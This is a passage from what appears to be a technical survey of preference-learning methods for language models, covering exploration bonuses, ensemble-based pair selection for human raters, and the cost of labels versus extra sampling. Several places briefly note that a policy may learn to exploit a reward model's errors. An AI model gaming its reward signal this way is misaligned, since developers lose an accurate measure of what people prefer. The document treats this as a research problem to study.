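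The number of comparisons required then grows with the seventh power of R_max, so doubling R_max from 5 to 10 multiplies this bound by 128. The XPO bound on the number of rounds contains the factor exp(4R_max), which becomes about 485 million times larger with the same change. The hidden constants differ, so these figures show how fast the bounds grow, not how many labels each method needs.

Chen and colleagues prove the main result for linear preferences, where the win probability is a weighted sum of d known features of a pair, and extend it to more general models. The bound is proportional to d. Giving every pair its own feature would always satisfy the linear assumption, but d would then be far too large for the bound to be useful.

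Their experiments use a simpler bonus, because generating fresh responses during every update was too slow. It depends only on the rival's responses:

σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

This increases as the policy makes the rival's responses less likely, so in practice it resembles XPO's term. Chen and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a reward model as the rater:

| Method | Win rate, similar prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average length |
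|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

The win rates in the first two columns come from the same reward model that labeled the training data. On these, SE-POPO gained only about one point over DPO. Its gain was larger on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. Chen and colleagues consider such scores a poor guide, because developers usually train and test with the same kind of rater. They also observe that lowering the probability of existing responses encourages longer ones.

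A separate test supports their explanation of lopsided comparisons. With plain DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy raised the win rate against the starting model from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When one response always came from the reference model, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed.

### Rewarding surprise

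XPO and SE-POPO compare the policy with another model. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small network to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the chosen token, and uses the prediction error as a bonus for that token. The network keeps learning during training, so a continuation that the policy uses often becomes predictable and gets a smaller bonus.

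The bonus is zero if the policy chose its most likely token. Otherwise, the program scales the predictor's error on the next hidden state and adds it to the usual reward. The text so far and the new token fully determine that state, so the error comes from the predictor's limitations, not from randomness. It may therefore be large for a new idea, a rare name or nonsense. The reward model has to discourage nonsense, and the KL penalty helps.

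Sun and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with ten responses per post. These are three of their four models:

| Model and training | Distinct word sequences | Similarity in meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, supervised | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2B, RLHF | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B, with curiosity | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B, supervised | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
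| Gemma 7B, RLHF | 0.12 | 0.76 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 7B, with curiosity | 0.14 | 0.75 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 0.35 | 0.56 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RLHF | 0.23 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with curiosity | 0.29 | 0.66 | 3.49 |

The curiosity bonus kept the reward at least as high as standard RLHF did, but it increased variety in wording more than in meaning. For Llama 3.2 3B, it restored about half of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only about a tenth of the variety in meaning. For Gemma 7B, it restored less than a tenth of either.

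Results were better on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions. Gemma 2B recovered about 40% of the variety in meaning it had lost, and its wording became slightly more varied than before RLHF. The reward scores come from the same reward model used in training, so they would not show whether the policy had learned to exploit that model's errors.

### Counting similar responses

A simpler measure of novelty is how often a response has already appeared. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add to the DPO objective a bonus of

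α / √(N(x, y) + λ),

where N(x, y) is the number of times that response y to prompt x is in the data and λ is a small constant. They derive it from an upper confidence bound, which is the highest reward still consistent with the labels. The bonus shrinks as labels accumulate because the reward becomes more certain.

Exact counts are useless for long text because almost every response appears at most once. Bai and colleagues therefore use coin flips to estimate counts. Each time a response enters the data, the program assigns it a list of random numbers, each either 1 or −1. A small network learns to predict this list from the response's hidden state.

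If a response has appeared once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average square of the numbers is 1. If it has appeared four times with four different lists, the best prediction is the mean of those lists, and the average square falls to 1/4. After N appearances, it is 1/N. The network makes similar predictions for similar hidden states, so near-copies of a response share a count.

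For linear rewards, Bai and colleagues prove that total losses grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Their bound still grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights, for the same reason as XPO's. They report gains on instruction-following benchmarks with two models, using a reward model to rank the responses.

Like the score-function estimator, the count bonus can reinforce a rare response only after the policy has sampled it.

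### A bonus from hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty directly from the language model's hidden states. For each response, they average the final-layer states over all tokens and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼ hⱼᵀ,

where the sum runs over the earlier responses and I is the identity matrix. In linear regression, this quantity indicates how uncertain a prediction for h would be after training on the earlier vectors.

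If λ = 1 and two earlier responses are both at (1, 0), another response at (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/3, while one at (0, 1) gets a bonus of 1. If every response had its own dimension, the bonus for a response seen N times would be 1/(N + λ), the square of the count bonus. Using hidden states allows similar responses to be counted together without training another network.

Tuyls and colleagues first used the bonus without changing the policy. Their algorithm samples a large pool of answers, picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the answer with the highest bonus. A checker compares each chosen answer with a known solution or, if the answer is a program, runs it. They measured the average number of answers checked before finding a correct one. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this improved by more than 50% over random picks from the same pool on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming test and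 the number puzzle Game of 24.

The strongest models almost always benefited from the method, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. The gains were largest on hard questions, and Phi-4 improved threefold on the hardest number puzzles. The method did not help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the hidden states without being correct.

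This method reduces how many responses need checking, but it doesn't save computation, because the program has to generate the whole pool first. It could suit preference data, where people's time costs more than extra samples, and Tuyls and colleagues mention expert annotators as a possible use. But checking succeeds if any of the selected answers is correct, whereas a rater's choice between two responses is informative only if they differ in a way people care about.

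They also tried adding the bonus to the logits at every token, which removes the need for a pool. On 200 hard mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B solved fewer with this method than with ordinary sampling when it had up to about 500 to 640 attempts per problem, and solved more when it had more attempts than that.

Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the reward during training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They computed the bonus by comparing each response only with others in the same group, so they kept no record of earlier batches. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

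Ordinary GRPO raised pass@k above the untrained model's for small k but lowered it for large k. The policy trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the untrained model at large k. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it needed 80 attempts to match what ordinary GRPO achieved with 256.

### Discovery or sharpening

Tuyls and colleagues describe growing evidence that standard reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model, which means it raises the probability of behaviour the model could already produce. They argue that exploration may go beyond this. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model can in principle produce any text. The practical question is whether a bonus can lead to responses so unlikely that ordinary sampling would never find them.

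Selecting answers from a pool can't lead a model to new text, because the model had already generated every answer in the pool. The gain of more than 50% came from bringing out rare answers.

The training results show that the bonus preserves or strengthens rare abilities, but they don't establish that it creates new ones. If, before training, a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, its pass@256 is 23%. Raising that success rate to 1% raises pass@256 to 92% without adding any answer the model could not already give. Failure in 256 attempts is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 1% success rate fails all 256 attempts 8% of the time.

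A stronger test would sample the untrained model many thousands of times on the problems that only the trained model solved, and count the solutions that use the same idea as the trained model's. Computing the untrained model's probability for each new solution would be quicker but misleading, because the exact wording of any long answer is extremely improbable.

Theory suggests that the base model's knowledge matters. Tuyls and colleagues report that Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that using this kind of bonus at test time saves computation in a simplified language model whose features stay fixed. The result is about how efficiently a program can search with features the model already has, and it doesn't show that a bonus can find good text when those features fail to distinguish it from nonsense.

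*Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that information about the goal can help more than undirected variety. The paper compared three ways of sampling from Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 health questions, with the same number of attempts for each method. Branching at tokens where the model was uncertain produced acceptable answers less often than ordinary sampling. Showing the model its failed answer and the criteria it had not met, then asking for a revision, worked best.

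The training method HeRL revises the failed answers with the highest scores and trains on both the originals and the best revision. It also gives a failed answer a bonus equal to 5% of the score improvement its revision achieved. The bonus therefore rewards answers that are easy to improve rather than merely unfamiliar.

The revised answers may be very unlikely in response to the original question alone, but they are likely once the criteria are in the prompt as feedback, so the model could already write them. During training, HeRL computes a revision's probability with the feedback still in the prompt. Any improvement without feedback therefore has to come from generalisation.

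HeRL also depends on written criteria, which a language model judge applies. A developer who collects comparisons to learn what people value doesn't yet have such criteria, but could ask raters to explain what an answer lacks.

These experiments trained the policy using reward models, checkers or a language model as judge, and none collected new human comparisons for training. Checkers remain accurate on unfamiliar answers, but a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike its training data, which a novelty bonus encourages. Tuyls and colleagues list exploration without a checker as an open problem because the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. New human labels could correct these errors if raters see the unfamiliar responses before the policy learns to exploit them.

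## Which candidate answers should people be asked to compare?

ReQueST constructs informative trajectories from scratch, but nobody has a reliable way to construct the most informative pair of text responses. Developers instead sample many candidates from a language model, score the possible pairs with an acquisition function and send the highest-scoring pair to a rater. Early evidence for this approach on text was discouraging.

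### A negative result from 2022

Gleave and Irving wanted to use fewer labels because 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. They built an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each reward model a new, random final layer and then fine-tuned its whole network. They trained each one on a random half of the labels, with double weight on each label.

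At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons from a fixed pool of summary pairs and revealed the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. One selection rule took the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to even. Another took the comparison on which the members' predicted win probabilities varied most. A third picked a member at random and took the comparison with that member's highest predicted reward. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

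Choosing pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50% can waste labels on pairs that raters disagree about. Disagreement within an ensemble is supposed to measure only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels can reduce, and Gleave and Irving tested whether it does. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as the rater, so they knew the true win probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the higher value explains only about 13% of the variation in error.

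They suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Staying close to that model means fewer labels are needed, but it limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several separate models or using ensembles with thousands of members.

There may also have been little to gain on this task, since a reward model of the same size agreed with the raters only 62% of the time even when trained on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons.

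### Ensembles that stay diverse

Dwaracherla and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, a reward model with an extra input z called the epistemic index. For a fixed z, it gives an ordinary reward, r(y | z). The spread of rewards across values of z represents the model's uncertainty. In the simplest version, z selects one member of an ensemble.

Their ensemble had ten small networks, which all read the same final-layer features from Gemini Nano, a small Google model whose weights stayed fixed. Training minimised

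average over z of the prediction loss for r(y | z) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where θ contains the ensemble's weights and θ₀ their random starting values. The second term pulls each network back towards its own start. Labels can overcome this pull where they are plentiful, but elsewhere the networks keep their initial differences.

The later system of Asghari and colleagues does this differently. Each of its 100 ensemble members adds together the outputs of two networks, a random one that stays fixed and a trainable one. Suppose the fixed networks of two members give a pair of responses reward gaps of 2 and −1. If labels show that the true gap is 1, the trainable networks learn to add −1 and 2, and the members agree. Without relevant labels, nothing trains these networks to cancel the difference. The 100 members share one large language model and add well under 5% to its parameter count.

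A test of whether such an ensemble works has to score joint predictions of several choices, not just predictions of one choice at a time. Suppose one forecaster believes that a coin is fair, and another believes that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 50% on the next toss. But the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 25%, while the second gives it 50%, because the first toss would show which coin it is. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore scored both individual and joint predictions. Their ensemble predicted individual choices about as well as a single reward model did, and was much better at joint predictions.

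### Infomax and double Thompson sampling

They compared two ways of using this uncertainty, each starting from 100 sampled candidates. Infomax computes the probability that one response beats the other for every pair and every sampled z, then chooses the pair whose probability has the highest variance across z.

Double Thompson sampling draws one value of z at random and takes the response with the highest reward under it. It then draws new values until a different response has the highest reward, and takes that as the second. Both responses could therefore plausibly be the best. If no different response comes up within 30 draws, it picks the second at random.

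Suppose there are four candidates and an ensemble of two networks:

| Response | Reward from network 1 | Reward from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 0 |

One network gives C a 95% chance of beating D and the other gives it 5%, a variance of 0.20. The two networks give A a 73% and a 27% chance of beating B, a variance of 0.05, and every other pair has a variance below 0.01. Infomax therefore picks C and D for comparison, although both networks rate them as the worst responses. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B.

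To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each test prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that passive exploration reached after 30,000, and its advantage grew with the amount of feedback. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting responses that had no chance of being the best.

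Another baseline, Boltzmann exploration, favoured responses with a high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty. It was the best of the tested methods that used a single reward estimate, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. In one example, the simulated rater preferred a response 57.5% of the time, but the models trained with each method at some point predicted that it would usually lose. With double Thompson sampling, the prediction remained uncertain and was eventually corrected, while with Boltzmann exploration it was still wrong after 40,000 queries.

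### Choosing pairs while the policy learns

The language model never changed in those experiments. Asghari and colleagues combined pair selection with a policy that learns continuously, starting from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses with top-5 sampling, which makes 120 possible pairs. Like infomax, the program selects the pair with the highest variance in predicted choice across the 100 ensemble members. After each batch of 64 prompts, it updates the reward model and then the policy.

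Infomax underperformed in the earlier work, and Asghari and colleagues do not say why they returned to it. Updating the policy may reduce infomax's main weakness, because poor responses become rarer among the candidates as the policy improves.

The policy update uses pairs of responses Y and Y′. It raises or lowers the log-probability of Y in proportion to

p(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where p comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent weights. The program uses each pair in both orders. If Y has an 80% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. With ε = 0.05, an illustrative value, they become +0.35 and −0.25.

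The nudge matters because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse final results. The nudge may help because lowering the probability of a response moves that probability to other text, which may be worse. With the nudge, the update raises the probabilities of sampled responses slightly more than it lowers them.

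The offline method takes all its responses from the original policy. The full method matched the offline method's results with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000.

### What the tenfold saving includes

This tenfold figure combines the gain from learning online with the gain from selecting pairs. To separate the two, Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that drew pairs at random. Its win rates fell between those of the offline method and the full method. The full method's reward model also had a more complex final part, but they found that this change didn't help the other algorithms. The full method's advantage over the random version, which is smaller than the tenfold figure, therefore probably comes from selection.

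Online learning has advantages that don't depend on which pair the rater sees. New responses come from an improved policy, and the reward model lets the policy also train on pairs that people haven't labeled. In each cycle, the program generates responses to another 64 prompts and uses only the reward model to compare the best with the worst.

The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It turned its scores into choices using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learner assumes, and it also judged the final policies. The saving might be smaller with human raters, because their choices can depart from that formula in ways that more labels don't correct.

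The paper's larger claim, a thousandfold saving at one million labels, is an extrapolation. It assumes that each method's win rate after n labels follows

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)⁻ᵇ,

with a and b fitted separately for each method. At one million labels, the projection says that the offline method would need a billion, about 5,000 times as many as in the experiments. The result is very sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as high for the full method as for the offline one. If it were 1.5 times as high, the saving at a million labels would be about 70.

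Asghari and colleagues call the pair with the highest variance "infomax" and the pair with the lowest "infomin". In their published examples, the infomax pair for the sentiment question described earlier was "positive" and "Neutral." For the question about Executive Order 6102, both infomax responses give the same reason for the order, but one supports that reason with a list of background points about the gold standard and the Depression, while the other mostly quotes the article. A rater's choice would show which kind of support people prefer.

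These examples come from the ensemble before it was trained on any labels, so its variance shows only that the responses have different features. It doesn't identify a gap in what the reward model has learned about preferences.

### Uncertainty from features and gradients

An ensemble is not the only way to estimate uncertainty. If the reward is linear in known features, and d is again the feature difference between two responses, a standard measure is

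u = √(dᵀ V⁻¹ d), with V = λI + Σ d dᵀ,

where the sum runs over the pairs that already have labels. This is the same kind of quantity as the bonus that Tuyls and colleagues computed from hidden states, but it applies to a pair instead of a single response.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use u to decide whether to request a label at all, and their algorithm does so only if u exceeds a threshold. Suppose λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A pair with d = (1, 0) starts with u = 1. After three labels on such pairs, u falls to 0.5 and the algorithm stops asking about them. A pair with d = (0, 1) still has u = 1, so the algorithm would still ask about it.

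For linear rewards, they prove that the number of labels stays below a bound proportional to k²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, however long the algorithm runs. Here k is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between a best response and a suboptimal one. Halving Δ quadruples the bound, which matters for text because many answers are nearly equally good.

The practical version, ADPO, trains a policy with DPO. When the model is confident about a comparison, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. In a test with a 7B model and a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, ADPO needed about half the labels and scored 0.35 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO on a set of benchmarks. The risk is that the model trains on its own confident mistakes without a person seeing them.

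Real reward models are not linear in fixed features. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the feature difference by a difference in gradients,

d = ∇r̂(y₁) − ∇r̂(y₂),

where r̂ is the policy's implied reward in DPO and the gradient is with respect to its weights. For a linear reward this gradient is just the list of features, so the measure extends the linear case. To make it affordable, they use gradients for a small set of added weights and compress them to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length so that the length of a response doesn't decide the selection.

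In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the program chose 50 for labelling. It updated V after each choice, which made it less likely to choose a near-copy of that pair in the same batch. With a reward model as the rater, policies trained on the chosen pairs generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs, across three models and two tasks. The advantage sometimes disappeared by the last round.

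The measure u ignores p, the chance that one response wins, so it can favour a pair with an obvious winner. Shen and colleagues therefore select pairs by their Fisher information, which includes the factor p(1 − p). Their rule, D-optimality, chooses the batch whose total information has the largest determinant. The determinant is high only if the batch covers every direction. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and p is 0.5 for every pair. Two pairs that differ by 2 in length alone give a total of 2 for length and 0 for accuracy, so the determinant is 0. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs only in accuracy, by 1, gives 1 for length and 0.25 for accuracy, so the determinant is 0.25.

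Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets, with existing reward models as raters. D-optimality and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results. These two rules worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining takes only minutes because the reward model is a small network on top of fixed features.

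Both approaches use the current model to approximate how a label would change it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks. The experiments suggest the approximations are useful when the features already describe what raters care about. If the features don't distinguish two ideas, u is small for a pair of answers that contrasts them.

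### Close contests or clear winners

Researchers disagree about how evenly matched the two responses should be. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes comparing responses with nearly equal rewards, because the outcome is the most ambiguous. This proposal is compatible with the Fisher information as long as the responses differ in other respects.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for fine-tuning. They collected responses from 30 open models, estimated rewards and uncertainty with an ensemble on fixed features, and had a large language model judge the selected pairs. They then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset.

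They propose two rules that look for large differences in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling, or DRTS, draws one ensemble member and takes its best response, then draws another and takes its worst. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the highest win probability under the most favourable plausible rewards. In the four-response example, both rules would compare A or B with C or D. The table gives improvements over the starting model, with scores between 0 and 1:

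| Selection rule | Fine-tuned policy, mean of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Fixed pair of models | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models. By this standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were worse than random for fine-tuning, and infomax was no better than random for reward models. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, but it often compared two strong ones, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

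Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset.

The method in the last row of the table helps explain the difference. It always pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model and assumes that the large model's response is better, so it uses no preference labels. It produced the best average for fine-tuned policies, mainly because of one chat benchmark, but by far the worst reward model. DPO can evidently improve a policy by contrasting good text with bad, even when a label would only confirm what the developer expected. A reward model has to learn what people prefer in less obvious cases. The reward-model column is therefore more relevant to a developer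 who wants to learn about preferences. In that column, the best rule beat random by 0.061.

Clear winners are also less useful when all the candidates come from one policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Across models of up to seven billion parameters and several automatic judges, the rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

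The rule did prevent some failures. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data with one of the judges, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to strong pretrained models, whose ordinary samples are already informative. But they tested only one rule, so a weakness in that rule could also explain the result. In experiments on Llama 2, Lin and colleagues found that a closely related rule did worse than random, while their own method did better. They suggest that pairs with large predicted gaps help early, when many predictions are wrong, but later mostly confirm what the model has already learned.

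### What changed after 2022

Shared pretraining can't fully explain the failure Gleave and Irving reported. Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble also relied on a single pretrained model, and its members shared even more of the network. But their training method preserved the differences between members, whereas Gleave and Irving's ensemble relied only on random final layers and random halves of the data to make its members differ.

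The later program also had more pairs to choose from. Gleave and Irving selected one comparison from 16 existing ones, while the later program's 100 new candidates form 4,950 pairs. This fits Gleave and Irving's caveat that newly constructed pairs might be more informative than those in a pool.

Noise in the labels is a less convincing explanation. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater would give the same answer only about 62% of the time on average if it judged the same pair twice. This makes it as noisy as a rater who picks the better response 75% of the time. But the noise followed the formula that the learner assumed, and the rater's scores came from a larger model in the same family, so its preferences may have been easier to learn than people's.

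The studies also measured success differently. The 2022 study measured accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the reward model could find the best of 100 responses, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on responses that could be the best. Melikidze and colleagues used a similar ensemble but tested the reward model on an external benchmark, where double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection. A more diverse ensemble is therefore not enough to make selection work in general.

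The results fit best with the view that selection helps when the candidates vary, the uncertainty estimates are good, and the rule picks pairs that suit how the labels will be used. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, though.

### When no candidate is new

Selection can make raters see a rare kind of response more often only if the policy sometimes produces it. Suppose each sample has a small probability q of being that kind. A random pair includes one with probability about 2q, and a set of N candidates includes one with probability about Nq. Even a perfect selection rule can therefore show it to raters at most N/2 times as often as random pairs do, which is 8 times with 16 candidates and 50 times with 100.

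This helps little when a kind of response has a probability of one in a million. Sampling sixteen candidates for each of 200,000 prompts produces 3.2 million responses, and about three would be of that kind if the policy didn't change. Top-5 sampling also rules out any response that needs a token outside the five most likely. Online learning can improve these odds only after such a response has appeared.

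If all the candidates make the same point, infomax still returns the pair with the highest variance, and a rater still has to compare them. With a threshold like that of Ji and colleagues, the program could skip the prompt and save the label, but the reward model would learn nothing new from that prompt. Asghari and colleagues suggest selecting prompts as well as responses, which could direct labels to requests where the policy's responses vary.

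To get the missing kinds of response, a developer has to change how the candidates are generated, for example by asking the model to write several diverse replies together, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did. The candidates would then include responses of those kinds, which a selection rule could pick.

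## What does diverse preference data cost?

Developers use more computation to generate extra candidates, mainly so that they can buy fewer labels. Whether this saves money depends on the price of a label. Recent estimates range from a tenth of a cent for an AI judgement to about $55 for an expert's review.

### The price of a label

Most of the cost of a human label is the labeler's time. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison, which costs $1 at $12 an hour. Their 100,000 comparisons would therefore cost $100,000 and take more than four years of work. Short items are quicker to compare. The experimenter in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* needed about 20 seconds to compare two tunes, but could compare only about 200 pairs in a session. The work took full attention, because even reading at the same time made it impossible to remember the first tune.

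*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people with the language model GPT-5.2 at detecting hate speech in TikTok comments. The people earned £9 (about $12) an hour, and at that rate the cost per label works out to about 25 seconds per comment. Other estimates cover longer tasks. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) quotes a 2021 estimate of the general cost of a human annotation, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) divides the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project by its number of samples. Neither figure is a current market price. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses professors' salaries to estimate the cost of expert review of a research proposal.

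| Task | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Annotating an example, general estimate | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| Producing a sample of preference data | $1.30 to $1.55 | $0.010 to $0.019, including the text |
| Assessing research proposals | $54.90 per review | $0.0046 per comparison |

The costs for proposals are in different units, pairwise comparisons for the language model and reviews for experts. The language model ranks 30 proposals by comparing all 435 pairs, which costs about $2, while 30 expert reviews cost about $1,650.

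AI labels are cheap, but they don't quite measure human preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that AI judges' preferences between long answers differ substantially from people's, and that superficial features such as length or the year of a citation bias the AI judges in some cases. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons in one benchmark.

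Using a more elaborate judge doesn't necessarily help. When Melikidze and colleagues let their judge reason before scoring, it processed about 800 samples an hour instead of 12,000 and picked the preferred response slightly less often. They also tried a reward model that scored higher than their judge on a benchmark (0.839 vs. 0.744), but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse.

### Counting responses and computing time

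The full method of Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline method with 200,000. It also generated less text for labelling, even though it draws sixteen candidates per label and the offline method draws two. At 20,000 labels, it draws 320,000 responses, compared with 400,000 for the offline method.

Generating responses for policy updates doubles the amount of text each method produces. For every label, the full method generates sixteen responses to another prompt, while the offline method generates two more responses to each of its prompts.

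| | Offline method | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Responses for labelling | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Responses for policy updates | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Pairs in policy updates, counting both orders | 400,000 | 160,000 |

These counts leave out the reward model's computation. The full method scores all 640,000 responses and trains 100 small networks after every batch. Scoring a finished response takes one pass through the network, whereas generating it takes one pass per token, so scoring normally adds less computation than generation.

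The comparison is this favourable only because selection needs so many fewer labels. With N candidates per label, selection generates less text for labelling than random pairs only if it reduces the number of labels by a factor of more than N/2, which is 8 for 16 candidates and 50 for 100.

Melikidze and colleagues report that generating 30 responses to each of about 60,800 prompts took 600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 1.2 seconds per response. Judging every response took another 600 hours, and the selection loop took 32. In normal use, only the two selected responses to each prompt would need judging, which would take about 40 hours. The whole project, including failed experiments and repeated runs, used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Finding good settings for a new task can therefore take far more computing time than running the finished method.

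Using a smaller but varied set of models can reduce the number of responses generated while keeping most of the improvement. With all 30 models in the pool, one selection rule raised the fine-tuned policy's average score by 0.112. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it raised the score by 0.090 using a third as many responses. With the fifteen largest models, the improvement was only 0.017.

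Online learning also adds delays, because each round has to wait for the raters. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds. If the raters took an hour per batch, the collection would last about two weeks without a break. Ziegler and colleagues found that by the time they identified a careless rater, that person's labels might already have been used in training. They recommended collecting larger batches to allow time for checks.

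### When extra sampling pays

Let P be the price of a label and c the cost of generating and scoring one response. If selection from N candidates needs only a fraction f of the labels that random pairs need for the same result, it is cheaper when

f(P + Nc) < P + 2c, or P > c(fN − 2) / (1 − f).

*Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of generating and labelling a pair about helpfulness at roughly one cent, using a small model to write the text. Half a cent per response is therefore a cautious value for c. It gives these minimum label prices:

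| Labels still needed | 16 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any price | $0.04 |
| 50% | $0.06 | $0.48 |
| 80% | $0.27 | $1.95 |
| 90% | $0.62 | $4.40 |

If human labels cost $1 each, generating sixteen candidates is worth the cost even when selection saves only a tenth of the labels. With 100 candidates, selection has to save about a third. If AI labels cost one cent each, generating sixteen candidates is worth the cost only when selection saves more than three quarters of the labels. Extra sampling is therefore easiest to justify for human labels, especially expert ones.

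Longer answers from larger models cost more to generate, and these thresholds rise in proportion. At five cents per response, every price in the table is ten times as high. The formula also assumes that selected pairs take no longer to judge than random ones. If they take twice as long, halving the number of labels saves no labeling time. If selection doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, as Gleave and Irving found, it isn't worth paying for.

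Training costs little compared with human labeling. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. At 50 cents each, 10,000 human labels cost $5,000.

### How far raters agree

Checking label quality requires extra labels. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their requests to five raters each, which increased the total number of labels by a fifth. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts, and with each other about 60% of the time.

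Such averages depend on which pairs the raters saw. If p is the chance that the better response wins, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table applies this formula to pairs with assumed reward gaps of 0.1, 0, 1, 6 and 0:

| Pair | Better response wins | Two raters agree | What labels add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 52% | 50% | Almost nothing |
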